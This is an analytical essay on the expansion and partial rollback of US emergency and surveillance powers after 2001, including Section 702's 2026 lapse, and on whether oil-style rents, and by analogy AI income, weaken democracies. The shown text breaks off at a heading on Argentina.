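The United States had gone a decade without a peer when 19 men hijacked four airliners on September 11, 2001, and killed nearly 3,000 people. The commission that investigated the attacks estimated that al-Qaeda spent $400,000 to $500,000 on them. The United States was then spending about $300 billion a year on its armed forces. The attacks did not reduce its lead over other states, but its government took on powers of the kind that earlier presidents had claimed in major wars.

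### Force without an end date

Three days after the attacks, Congress authorised the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against whoever he determined had planned or aided them, or had sheltered those who did. The Senate voted 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1. Barbara Lee, who cast the only vote against, called it a blank check. The authorisation named no country and had no end date, and by 2016 Presidents Bush and Obama had cited it for actions in 14 countries. In 2011 an American drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda propagandist and American citizen. The government relied on a secret Justice Department opinion, which a court forced it to release three years later. At the end of 2025 Congress repealed its authorisations for two wars against Iraq but left the 2001 authorisation in force.

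Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, by 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. The Act let the FBI search a home and tell the owner afterwards, and made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share what they found. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court to order businesses to hand over "any tangible things" it wanted for a terrorism or spying investigation. The Act also widened the use of national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand phone and bank records without a judge's approval. The Justice Department's inspector general counted about 8,500 such requests in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004. Congress gave 16 of the Act's provisions an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

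### Detention and interrogation

In January 2002 the government began sending prisoners to the naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, where its lawyers thought American courts had no authority. It eventually held about 780 men there, and claimed that the president's powers as commander-in-chief and the authorisation of force let him hold enemy fighters until the war ended. It also claimed this power over American citizens such as José Padilla. After federal agents arrested him at a Chicago airport in 2002, the military held him without charge for three and a half years.

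This time the Supreme Court set limits on the government before the danger had passed. In *Hamdi* (2004) it accepted that the government could detain an American captured in Afghanistan, but ruled that he could contest the reasons before a neutral decision-maker. On the same day, in *Rasul*, it let foreigners at Guantánamo ask a court for release. In 2005 Congress tried to remove that right. After the Court struck down the president's military tribunals in *Hamdan* (2006), Congress authorised new ones within months and tried again to keep the prisoners out of court. In *Boumediene* (2008) five of the nine justices ruled that the Constitution itself gave the prisoners a right to a hearing.

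The president obeyed each ruling, which Lincoln had not done when Taney ruled against him. But *Boumediene* came six and a half years after the first prisoners arrived at Guantánamo, and by then the government had released most of them. Fifteen men were still there in January 2025. The government had also moved Padilla to a civilian court before the justices could decide whether to hear his case. In two of the four cases, the Court mainly told the president to follow existing law, and a friendly Congress responded by changing it.

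The opinions on interrogation came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. In August 2002 it told the White House that causing pain was torture only if the pain was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death, and that the president could override the law against torture in wartime. The CIA waterboarded three prisoners and used other harsh methods on dozens. The opinion leaked in June 2004, weeks after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq became public. Jack Goldsmith, a conservative law professor who then ran the office, withdrew it. His successors approved the same methods on narrower grounds in 2005, and the methods remained available until President Obama banned them in 2009. Congress wrote a ban into law in 2015.

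### Wiretapping without warrants

In October 2001 President Bush secretly let the National Security Agency (NSA) wiretap without the court approval that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required. The agency listened to international calls and read emails when it suspected one party of links to terrorism, and it collected bulk records of who had contacted whom. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the administration thought FISA's procedures too burdensome and relied on other legal theories. The main theory was that the Constitution let the president order this surveillance as commander-in-chief. Only a small number of officials, a few leaders in Congress and the surveillance court's presiding judge knew about the program.

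By early 2004 Goldsmith and his colleagues had concluded that part of the programme was illegal. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve the programme's renewal. On March 10 two senior White House aides went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme anyway, but backed down when Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign in an election year.

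No court or election had forced the president to give way, so the episode is strong evidence that officials who can refuse are a real restraint. The result was fairly modest, though: the government stopped collecting internet records in bulk, but in July it persuaded the surveillance court to approve the same collection under a different law.

The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year at the administration's request. In January 2007 the surveillance court approved a version of the programme, but that May it required separate approval for each target, which the administration said created an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 and replaced it in July 2008 with an Act that added Section 702 to FISA. The Act, which the Senate approved by 69 votes to 28, also protected phone companies from lawsuits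 over their earlier cooperation. Much of the original programme had become lawful within seven years of its secret start.

### Records of nearly every call

The NSA's collection of domestic telephone records became public later. From 2006 the surveillance court ordered phone companies to hand over the records every day under Section 215. They showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant to terrorism because some of the records in it might be.

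An analyst needed a reasonable suspicion about one number, and could then look at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, illustrated in 2014 what this meant. If every number has 75 new contacts, the three steps reach

$$75 + 75^2 + 75^3 = 427{,}575$$

numbers. The NSA started from nearly 300 numbers in 2012. Without any overlap, that would have covered about 128 million others, though in practice there must have been a great deal of overlap.

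More than a dozen judges approved the programme, and the intelligence committees knew about it. But in March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later newspapers published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked to them.

In January 2014 the board concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 didn't authorise the programme. It found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court reached the same view of the law in May 2015, and in June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. Under the act, phone companies kept the records and the government could request only those within two steps of a suspect.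 The government still received 534 million records in 2017 while pursuing 40 targets. The NSA shut the system down in early 2019 after finding that companies had sent it records it had no right to see, and Section 215 lapsed in 2020.

Of all the surveillance powers the government gained after 2001, this is the one it mostly gave up, contrary to the ratchet theory. But this power had produced almost nothing. The government has fought much harder to keep Section 702, which its intelligence agencies consider far more useful.

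### How often the government looks for Americans

Section 702 lets the agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad through American companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification describing the kinds of information they want and the rules for handling it. The surveillance court approves the certification for up to a year, but no judge approves each target. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get those messages too, and can search the collection for that American without a warrant.

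The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the figures in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI search terms for Americans | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms for Americans at three other agencies | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches for Americans in records without contents | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

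According to an official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, the FBI ran 119,383 searches in 2022. The total for 2021 was close to three million, although more than half of those searches concerned possible victims of foreign hackers. The FBI's years run from December to November.

The counting rules can make the total too high or too low. The FBI counts an email address once, no matter how many times its agents search for it, but a person with ten addresses and phone numbers can count as ten. When agents run 50 searches as a batch and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets, so its searches cover a small part of the data collected.

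Even so, a fall of 94% in three years is too large to be an artifact of how searches were counted. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Locke Step, cites an April 2022 court ruling that found more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The FBI then tightened its procedures. In 2024 Congress wrote many of them into law and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. Agents now generally need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American, and from the FBI's deputy director if the person is a politician or journalist. ODNI attributes the low numbers largely to such controls and to agents' caution.

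The true numbers may be higher. On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court ruled on filters that let analysts narrow a broad search to one American's messages without the approval or records that the law requires. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* describes reports that the court treated this as a search of that person and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that such searches escaped both the audits and the annual count. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of the FBI's searches followed the rules in the year to April 2025. At that rate, about 100 of the 7,413 searches would have been improper, but an audit of logged searches reveals little about unlogged ones. The law required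 the government to release the ruling or a summary by September 13, and in late October two senators complained that it had released neither.

Congress also expanded Section 702 in 2024 to cover the international drug trade. According to ODNI, the surveillance court rejected the government's first application to use the new power because its rules did not protect Americans well enough, and approved an amended version in April 2025.

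### What Congress did in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress has always given the law an expiry date and has made most of its changes when renewing it. Members of both parties wanted to require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, told Congress in January that requiring a warrant for information the government had already collected lawfully would be a mistake (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). But in 2025 a federal court in New York had concluded that such searches generally need a warrant, the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case is on appeal.

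President Trump asked for 18 more months without changes. Republican leaders had a majority in both chambers but kept losing votes.

| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 17 | Five years, with some changes | House rejects it |
| April 17 | 18 months, unchanged | 20 Republicans help to block it |
| April 17 | Extension to April 30 | House agrees, then the Senate |
| April 29 | Three years, with limited changes | House passes it, 235 to 191 |
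| April 30 | 45 more days | Congress passes it; House vote 261 to 111 |
| June 5 | The House's three-year bill | Senate declines to take it up, 47 to 52 |
| June 11 | Three more weeks | House rejects it, 198 to 218 |

Kim (2026), in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, describes the first night's defeats as embarrassing for the Republican leadership. The House's three-year bill would have required lawyers' approval for FBI searches and set prison terms of up to five years for deliberate misuse, but it would not have required a warrant. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reported that the speaker added a ban on a government digital currency to win over conservatives. The Senate's Republican leader had already ruled out such a ban.

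Privacy was only part of the reason the last attempt to renew Section 702 of FISA failed. Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte held the post. The law expired on June 12. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had noted that this would be its first lapse since 2008.

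The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the law keeps existing court orders valid until they expire, and that the court had approved another year of collection in March. The agencies can therefore continue collecting until March 17, 2027. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies refused to cooperate.

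Letting the orders run out would make a much bigger difference. The government would generally need an individual order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. ODNI counts about 600 targets under individual FISA orders in 2025 and nearly 350,000 under Section 702. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order might have brought back something like the 2001 arrangement, with a president authorising surveillance that Congress had declined to renew.

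After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, some of their leaders pressed to renew FISA Section 702 before the new Congress met. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, names Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees. Ron Wyden, a senator who has sought a warrant requirement for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would avoid a separate vote on warrants. In early December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still described the question as unsettled. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported fears that the defence bill itself might fail for the first time in decades.

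### Whether to trust presidents in an emergency

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would give presidents wide discretion in emergencies. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that a competent government often cannot increase security without reducing liberty, so the right balance changes when a threat grows. They say presidents make mistakes in emergencies, but also in normal times. Judges know less about the threat and act more slowly, so the harm they do by blocking good measures may outweigh the benefit of blocking bad ones. Posner and Vermeule also doubt the ratchet theory, which holds that powers gained in an emergency tend to outlast it. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents much more than law does.

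Their case is most persuasive for the first weeks after an attack, when nobody knew whether another was coming. It is much weaker for telephone records, which the government collected in bulk for 14 years. Public opinion could not restrain a programme that the public didn't know about, and Congress took two years to end it after people found out.

Goldsmith argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that presidents became more constrained. He says courts, Congress, journalists, inspectors general, government lawyers and campaigners watched Bush more closely than any earlier wartime president and forced him to revise his policies. Obama then kept many of the revised policies because Congress and the courts had approved them. On this view, legal limits can make a president's remaining powers more secure.

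Snowden's disclosures a year later complicated this argument. Judges and congressional committees had already been overseeing the telephone programme, and had let it continue under an interpretation of the law that an appeals court rejected after hearing both sides. Presidents can also dismiss overseers, as Trump did in January 2025 when he removed the oversight board's three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

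Civil liberties groups point to the surveillance powers the government kept. Section 702 had about 89,000 targets in 2013 and has almost four times as many now. In a November 2026 letter quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*, a coalition wrote that constitutional protections "should not depend on who is president". Trump and Kash Patel, now the FBI director, both called for major reform during the 2024 campaign, then defended the programme once they were running it. Goldsmith's account fits detention and interrogation, where the worst practices ended. The critics are closer to the truth about surveillance because, although the FBI searches the data for Americans far less often, the agencies collect more than ever.

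### Why a weak enemy was enough

Al-Qaeda could kill people in the United States without warning, and that was enough to justify collecting the telephone records of the whole country, even though the group could not have invaded it, ruined its economy or defeated its army. A government with decisive AI superiority would still face enemies of this kind, and might have better reason to fear them if AI helped small groups build more dangerous weapons. The security argument for surveillance would therefore remain even if China or Russia were no longer a rival.

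The case for renewing Section 702 in June 2026 hardly depended on great powers. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (Senate Republican Leader, 2026) quotes Trump crediting the law with military success in Venezuela and Iran, both far weaker than the United States. Great powers do still matter to the current argument for the law, which intelligence agencies also use against foreign governments.

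The United States retreated from some of these powers, perhaps because the enemy was weak enough to make that safe. But in nearly every case, someone inside the government first had to object or talk to a journalist. Comey and Goldsmith refused to approve what they thought was illegal, and Snowden copied files he could read only because the NSA needed people to run its computers. If AI systems did that work, fewer people would be able to object or leak.

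## Democracies that grew rich on oil and gas

A government that could watch and police its citizens with very few people would still need money, and most democracies raise it by taxing what people earn and spend. Countries rich in oil and gas show what can happen when a government gets its money elsewhere. Oil and gas income has probably helped dictators stay in power since about 1980, but it is much less clear that it endangers a country that is already democratic.

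### Why untaxed citizens might lose influence

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning of a state that receives large rents from foreigners. A government that lives on taxes has to persuade or force people to pay, and people who pay tend to ask what they are getting. According to Cox and colleagues, English taxpayers in the 1830s wouldn't fund a police force until they controlled it. A government that sells oil doesn't need to tax its citizens, so it doesn't have to listen to them.

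*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes other ways oil might help a ruler. Oil money can pay for jobs and subsidies that keep people content, and for soldiers to suppress unrest. A government can also use it to stop independent businesses and associations from forming. Oil can also make a country rich without creating the educated, specialised workforce that has pressed for democracy elsewhere.

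*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led villagers to monitor their officials more, while a "windfall" treatment did not. This is some evidence that taxes matter, but the historical evidence is less clear. The political scientist John Waterbury found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy, and Roman citizens gained the secret ballot after they had stopped paying the war tax.

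### Oil and dictatorship

Ross's 2001 study was an early attempt to test the theory across the world, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. In simplified form, he estimated

$$D_{i,t} = a + b\,\text{Oil}_{i,t-5} + c\,D_{i,t-5} + \text{controls}$$

where $D$ is the level of democracy in country $i$ and year $t$, from 0 to 10, and $\text{Oil}$ is the value of fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. The controls include income, other mineral exports and the Muslim share of the population. Because the equation includes the level of democracy five years earlier, $b$ shows how oil is related to later changes. Ross found that $b$ was about −0.035. A country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP, would lose around 1.5 points in five years.

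The predicted damage was much smaller in richer countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year and exports all of it.

| Income per person before the discovery | Predicted change in democracy after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Taxation seems to have been only part of the reason. When Ross controlled for the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%. The tax effect also disappeared when he used tax figures from two or three years earlier, so people may react to a tax rise quickly or not at all.

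The study's main weakness is that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when Ross added "fixed effects", a result he reports in a footnote. Oil states differ from other states in many ways, and fixed effects are one way to remove the permanent differences, by comparing each country with its own past.

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in 2011, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that depended on oil or other minerals, they found only eight in which democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose. In 19, the two rose together. They also found no harm to democracy from oil in fixed-effects models of up to 163 countries.

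In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Most of the oil countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had democratised further and faster. A country's own past cannot show how it would have developed without oil. They also argued that two centuries of data concealed a change in who received the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. Governments then renegotiated contracts and nationalised fields, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

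To allow for the change, they estimated equations of the form

$$P_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \rho P_{i,t-5} + \beta O_{i,t-5} + \delta(O_{i,t-5} \times N_t) + \text{controls}$$

Here $P$ is a democracy score from 0 to 100, $O$ is oil income per person, and $N$ is 0 up to 1980 and 1 afterwards. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_t$ are fixed effects for countries and years. Oil's effect is $\beta$ before the break and $\beta + \delta$ after it. The estimate of $\delta$ is negative. After 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered the democracy score by about one point over five years. With the break in 1984 instead, the same increase lowered the score by 4.7 points.

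Such a large difference suggests that the exact size of the effect is not very reliable. Andersen and Ross also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change. But simpler comparisons show a similar pattern. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often as those with it.

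Researchers still disagree. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several other statistical methods and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy. But Ross's 2015 review cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative effect large enough to matter. The balance of evidence favours Andersen and Ross, but oil is far from the whole explanation for dictatorship. They estimate that it accounts for perhaps 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers since 1984.

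### Oil and established democracies

Studies that score every country on one scale of democracy can confuse whether oil keeps dictators in power with whether it brings down elected governments. Ross finds the evidence on democracies mixed. Some studies conclude that oil makes them more stable, and others find no effect. A smaller group of studies finds that oil helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poorer or weaker ones.

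In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the rich have a reason to overthrow democracy because the majority can tax them. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil money reduces this danger in very unequal countries, since a government can pay for what voters want without taxing the rich as heavily. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites his evidence that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

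Suppose voters want services that would cost the rich $30 billion a year in tax, and supporting a coup would cost the rich $20 billion, so the coup looks worthwhile. If oil pays for $20 billion of the services, the rich pay only $10 billion and do better to leave democracy alone. But if they expected a coup to give them all $20 billion of the oil money as well as saving them $10 billion in tax, it would again be worth $30 billion to them. On this account, oil therefore protects democracy only if the people who might overthrow it couldn't easily take the oil money.

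Elected leaders may also use oil money to make themselves harder to remove. Ross describes seven studies of local government, in countries including Brazil, India and the United States, that all found windfalls kept officials in office longer. In Brazilian municipalities that received larger transfers from the central government, federal auditors found more corruption, and the candidates for mayor were less educated. Longer tenure alone does not show whether voters are rewarding politicians for new roads, as they should in a democracy, or whether the money has bought off everyone who might have opposed them.

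### Norway's fund and spending rule

Norway had governed itself through a parliament since the nineteenth century, and all men and women could vote by 1913. It also had capable civil servants, courts and newspapers when drillers found the Ekofisk field in the North Sea in 1969. It was already rich, and rich democracies seldom break down.

Norwegian governments took most of the profit from the start. They created a state oil company in 1972, bought shares in oil fields, and now tax oil companies' profits at 78%. According to rentier theory, they should have been able to stop taxing their citizens.

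Parliament created a fund in 1990 to keep most of the income out of the annual budget. The government pays its oil and gas revenue into the fund, which invests only abroad, and Parliament votes to transfer money back each year. Under a guideline from 2001, the transfer should average no more than the return that the fund can expect after inflation, originally 4% and since 2017 3%. Measured in constant prices, the fund changes each year according to

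$$F_{t+1} = (1+r)F_t + O_t - S_t$$

where $F$ is the size of the fund, $r$ is its return, $O$ is new oil and gas revenue and $S$ is the amount the government spends. If $r$ is 3% and the government spends 3% of the fund, the spending uses up only the return. The new revenue remains invested, and the fund can go on paying after the oil has gone.

At the end of 2024 the fund was worth about 19.7 trillion kroner ($1.7 trillion), or around 3.5 million kroner for each resident. Three per cent of that is about 590 billion kroner. In recent years the fund has paid for roughly a fifth to a quarter of government spending, so Norway lives partly on rent. Most of the rest comes from taxes on people and businesses outside the oil industry, including a 25% sales tax. The spending rule has kept the government dependent on these taxpayers, even though the fund is large enough to replace much of what they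 pay for years.

The rule is only a political agreement, and a majority in Parliament could abandon it. The right-wing Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more of the money at home. Its leader became finance minister when the party joined the government in 2013, and she still held the post when the government cut the guideline from 4% to 3%. In 2022, when war in Ukraine drove up gas prices, the state earned more than a trillion kroner from oil and gas and saved most of it.

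*Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) treats the contrast between successful producers, such as Norway and Botswana, and the many failures as the main puzzle about resource wealth. It is hard to say how much of Norway's success comes from its fund, because Norway differed from most of the failures in nearly every respect before it found oil. Voters willing to accept the fund's spending rule might have kept their democracy without it.

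### Venezuela's long democracy and its collapse

Venezuela began exporting oil under a dictator, decades before it became a stable democracy. After an uprising removed the last military ruler in 1958, the main parties agreed to respect election results and share government jobs. In 1969 a president handed power to another party for the first time. The system survived the 1960s and 1970s, when armies overthrew most other democracies in South America.

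Dunning's theory fits these years well. Oil usually provided more than half of the government's revenue, so the government could spend on schools, wages and subsidies without taxing the rich heavily. Conservatives therefore had little reason to want the army back in power. In 1976 the government nationalised the oil industry and created a company, PDVSA, to run it.

The arrangement depended on the oil price. Successive governments had borrowed heavily during the boom, and prices fell in the 1980s. In 1989 President Carlos Andrés Pérez introduced an austerity programme that raised petrol prices and bus fares. Riots followed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people. Hugo Chávez, an army officer, led a failed coup in 1992 and won the presidential election in December 1998, when Venezuelan oil was selling for little more than $10 a barrel.

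Chávez began to remove checks on his power before the next boom. In 1999 an assembly that his supporters controlled wrote a new constitution, which lengthened the president's term and abolished the Senate. In April 2002 opponents removed him from office for two days. That December managers and workers at PDVSA went on strike to force him out, and production fell to a fraction of its normal level. The government outlasted the strike, dismissed about 18,000 employees and put loyal managers in charge, so the state no longer depended for its income on people who could refuse to produce oil.

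Oil prices rose for most of the next decade, passing $100 a barrel. PDVSA paid directly for clinics, food and education, which were popular with poor Venezuelans. From 2005, a fund under the president's control also spent tens of billions of dollars outside the normal budget. Venezuela had created a savings fund in 1998, but the government changed the fund's rules and withdrew most of the money within about five years. After three million people signed petitions for a vote on removing Chávez, one of his allies published their names, and many signers lost government jobs or contracts. In 2004 his supporters in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats.

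Oil made all of this easier but was not enough to cause it. Venezuela had been just as dependent on oil during its best democratic years, and its dependence was not enormously greater than Norway's. In 1995 fuel exports were 19% of GDP in Venezuela and 13% in Norway, according to Ross's 2001 figures. Peru's president closed Congress in 1992 without comparable oil wealth. Venezuela's established parties had lost public trust through corruption and years of falling living standards. Chávez's opponents also helped him by supporting a coup and then boycotting the 2005 legislative election, which left his side with every seat.

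The end of the boom is a harder test for rentier theory. If oil money frees a government from having to listen to its citizens, losing the money should make it listen again. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and in 2015 Venezuelans gave the opposition two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. But the Supreme Court blocked nearly everything the new legislature did, and Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, created a rival assembly in 2017. The economy shrank by about three-quarters in less than a decade, and American sanctions worsened the decline from 2017. In 2024 Maduro claimed to have won an election, though the opposition's copies of the voting records showed he had lost heavily. By then he depended less on taxpayers than on the courts and security forces, whose loyalty he could afford even in a ruined economy.

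### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that advanced AI will resemble oil more than the steam engine. It takes a lot of capital to produce, a few companies and states will probably control it, and they will need few people to earn money from it. Governments and companies would then lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people, as the rulers of some oil states have. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse".

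Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries' budgets begin to look more like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia, they would take it as a sign that the curse has started. They expect it to be stronger than oil's, because AI won't run out and can replace soldiers and officials as well as workers.

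People in resource-rich autocracies aren't always poor. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned about $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Omanis lived far better, but they had no more power to remove their ruler. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

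*The Intelligence Curse* uses Norway as its main example of a country that escaped the resource curse, and argues that a country probably needs to be democratic already to follow it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version objects that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, another of the paper's examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The reader also finds it implausible that AI could do every job while remaining safe enough for a few people to control. The first objection is fair, since Norway's experience shows only that a democracy can survive large resource rents. The second is a reason to worry about other dangers too, such as losing control of AI, but it doesn't make an AI version of the resource curse less likely if people do keep control.

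A more serious problem with the comparison is that AI income goes to companies before it reaches any government. Andersen and Ross argue that oil had little visible effect on democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profit. American AI companies are in roughly that position now, though they also have to keep spending on better models, while the owner of an oil field can simply keep pumping. The resource curse might therefore apply only if the government taxed these companies very heavily, took large stakes in them or took them over. Until then, the greater risk may be that the companies gain too much influence.

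Private ownership also weakens Dunning's reason for optimism. Oil money can spare the rich from taxes because the oil usually belongs to the state. Most of the income from AI would go to some of the richest people in the country, so voters who wanted a share would have to tax them. Von Knebel notes that elites have less to fear from democracy when they can move their capital abroad. He uses this to explain why oil states, whose wealth is in the ground, often stay authoritarian. AI companies can move profits abroad fairly easily today. A government that kept AI technology from leaving the country to preserve a decisive lead would make the companies' wealth harder to move and give their owners more reason to resist redistribution.

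Unlike oil, AI could also replace workers throughout the economy. Norway's nurses, builders and shopkeepers kept their jobs and went on paying tax, and even Venezuela needed oil workers, soldiers and clerks. If AI did most of this work, a government could have few wages left to tax, even if it saved its AI income as carefully as Norway saves its oil income.

Income from AI could also be much larger than income from oil. In Ross's 2001 list of oil-dependent states, fuel exports were worth 48% of GDP in Brunei, which ranked first, and under 16% in Norway. A country that got most of its income from AI would be outside the range of the oil studies, so we can't use their estimates to predict how it would behave. But an income several times as large seems unlikely to loosen a government's ties to its citizens less than oil income does.

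### Taxing tokens

Some researchers want to replace the lost taxes before governments lose interest in their citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose studying a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that language models process and for which AI companies charge. They borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that a government could raise by taxing work:

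$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which includes AI, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, but below 10% when capital receives 90%, which is far less than any rich democracy spends.

Under a 10% token tax, a customer's bill of $1 would bring the government ten cents. The tax would go to the country where people used the AI, wherever the computers were. Because companies might report too few tokens, the cloud firms that run the models would check the numbers. If they couldn't, the government would charge a standard amount for each kind of model, an idea that Irwin and colleagues take from Norway's taxation of oil. Inspectors would examine the model itself only as a last resort. Irwin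 and colleagues admit that reliable outside checks don't yet exist and that companies running their own models could escape the tax.

The proposed token tax is better at raising money than at keeping citizens influential. To avoid discouraging investment, it would apply only to final customers, so a firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used. A government funded mainly by token taxes would also depend on AI for its revenue, which is the danger raised by the comparison with oil. It would still need citizens as paying customers, which might give them some influence. But if their spending money came mostly from government benefits, the government would be taxing back its own payments. The paper also overstates the political danger by claiming that most people in Oman live in abject poverty.

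Irwin and colleagues expect the United States and China to resist the tax when smaller countries try to impose it, just as the United States threatened tariffs in response to European taxes on digital services. They propose that groups of countries act together. That wouldn't work against a country with decisive AI superiority, which could keep much more of the world's AI income for itself. Only its own legislature and voters could then insist that it save or share the money.

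## Whether rich and long-established democracies break down

Rich countries with long-established democracies, such as Norway when it found oil, almost never stop being democratic. This strong record supports the view that the United States could safely hold decisive AI superiority, but most of it comes from the past 75 years, when governments still needed their citizens to work, fight and pay taxes.

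### What counts as a consolidated democracy

The political scientists Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan wrote in 1996 that a democracy is consolidated once it is "the only game in town". They meant that no important group is trying to overthrow it or break away from the state, most people think democracy is the right way to govern even when the economy is doing badly, and politicians expect to settle their conflicts under the law.

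Samuel Huntington suggested a simpler test in 1991. The party that wins the first election after a dictatorship has to lose a later one and hand over power, and then the new winners have to do the same. Venezuela passed this test by 1974 and Hungary by 1998. Both now appear on lists of autocracies, so two peaceful handovers do not make a democracy safe.

Public attitudes may not be a good guide either. A study from 2020 combined answers to 52 survey questions from around the world and found that falling support for democracy tended to come before a fall in its quality. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, reran the analysis for different kinds of regime and found that the link came mainly from countries with free elections but weak checks on the executive. In liberal democracies, where those checks are stronger, the estimated effect was practically zero. In Hungary, Poland, Spain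 and the United States, support for democracy mostly rose while its quality fell.

### Argentina's income in 1975

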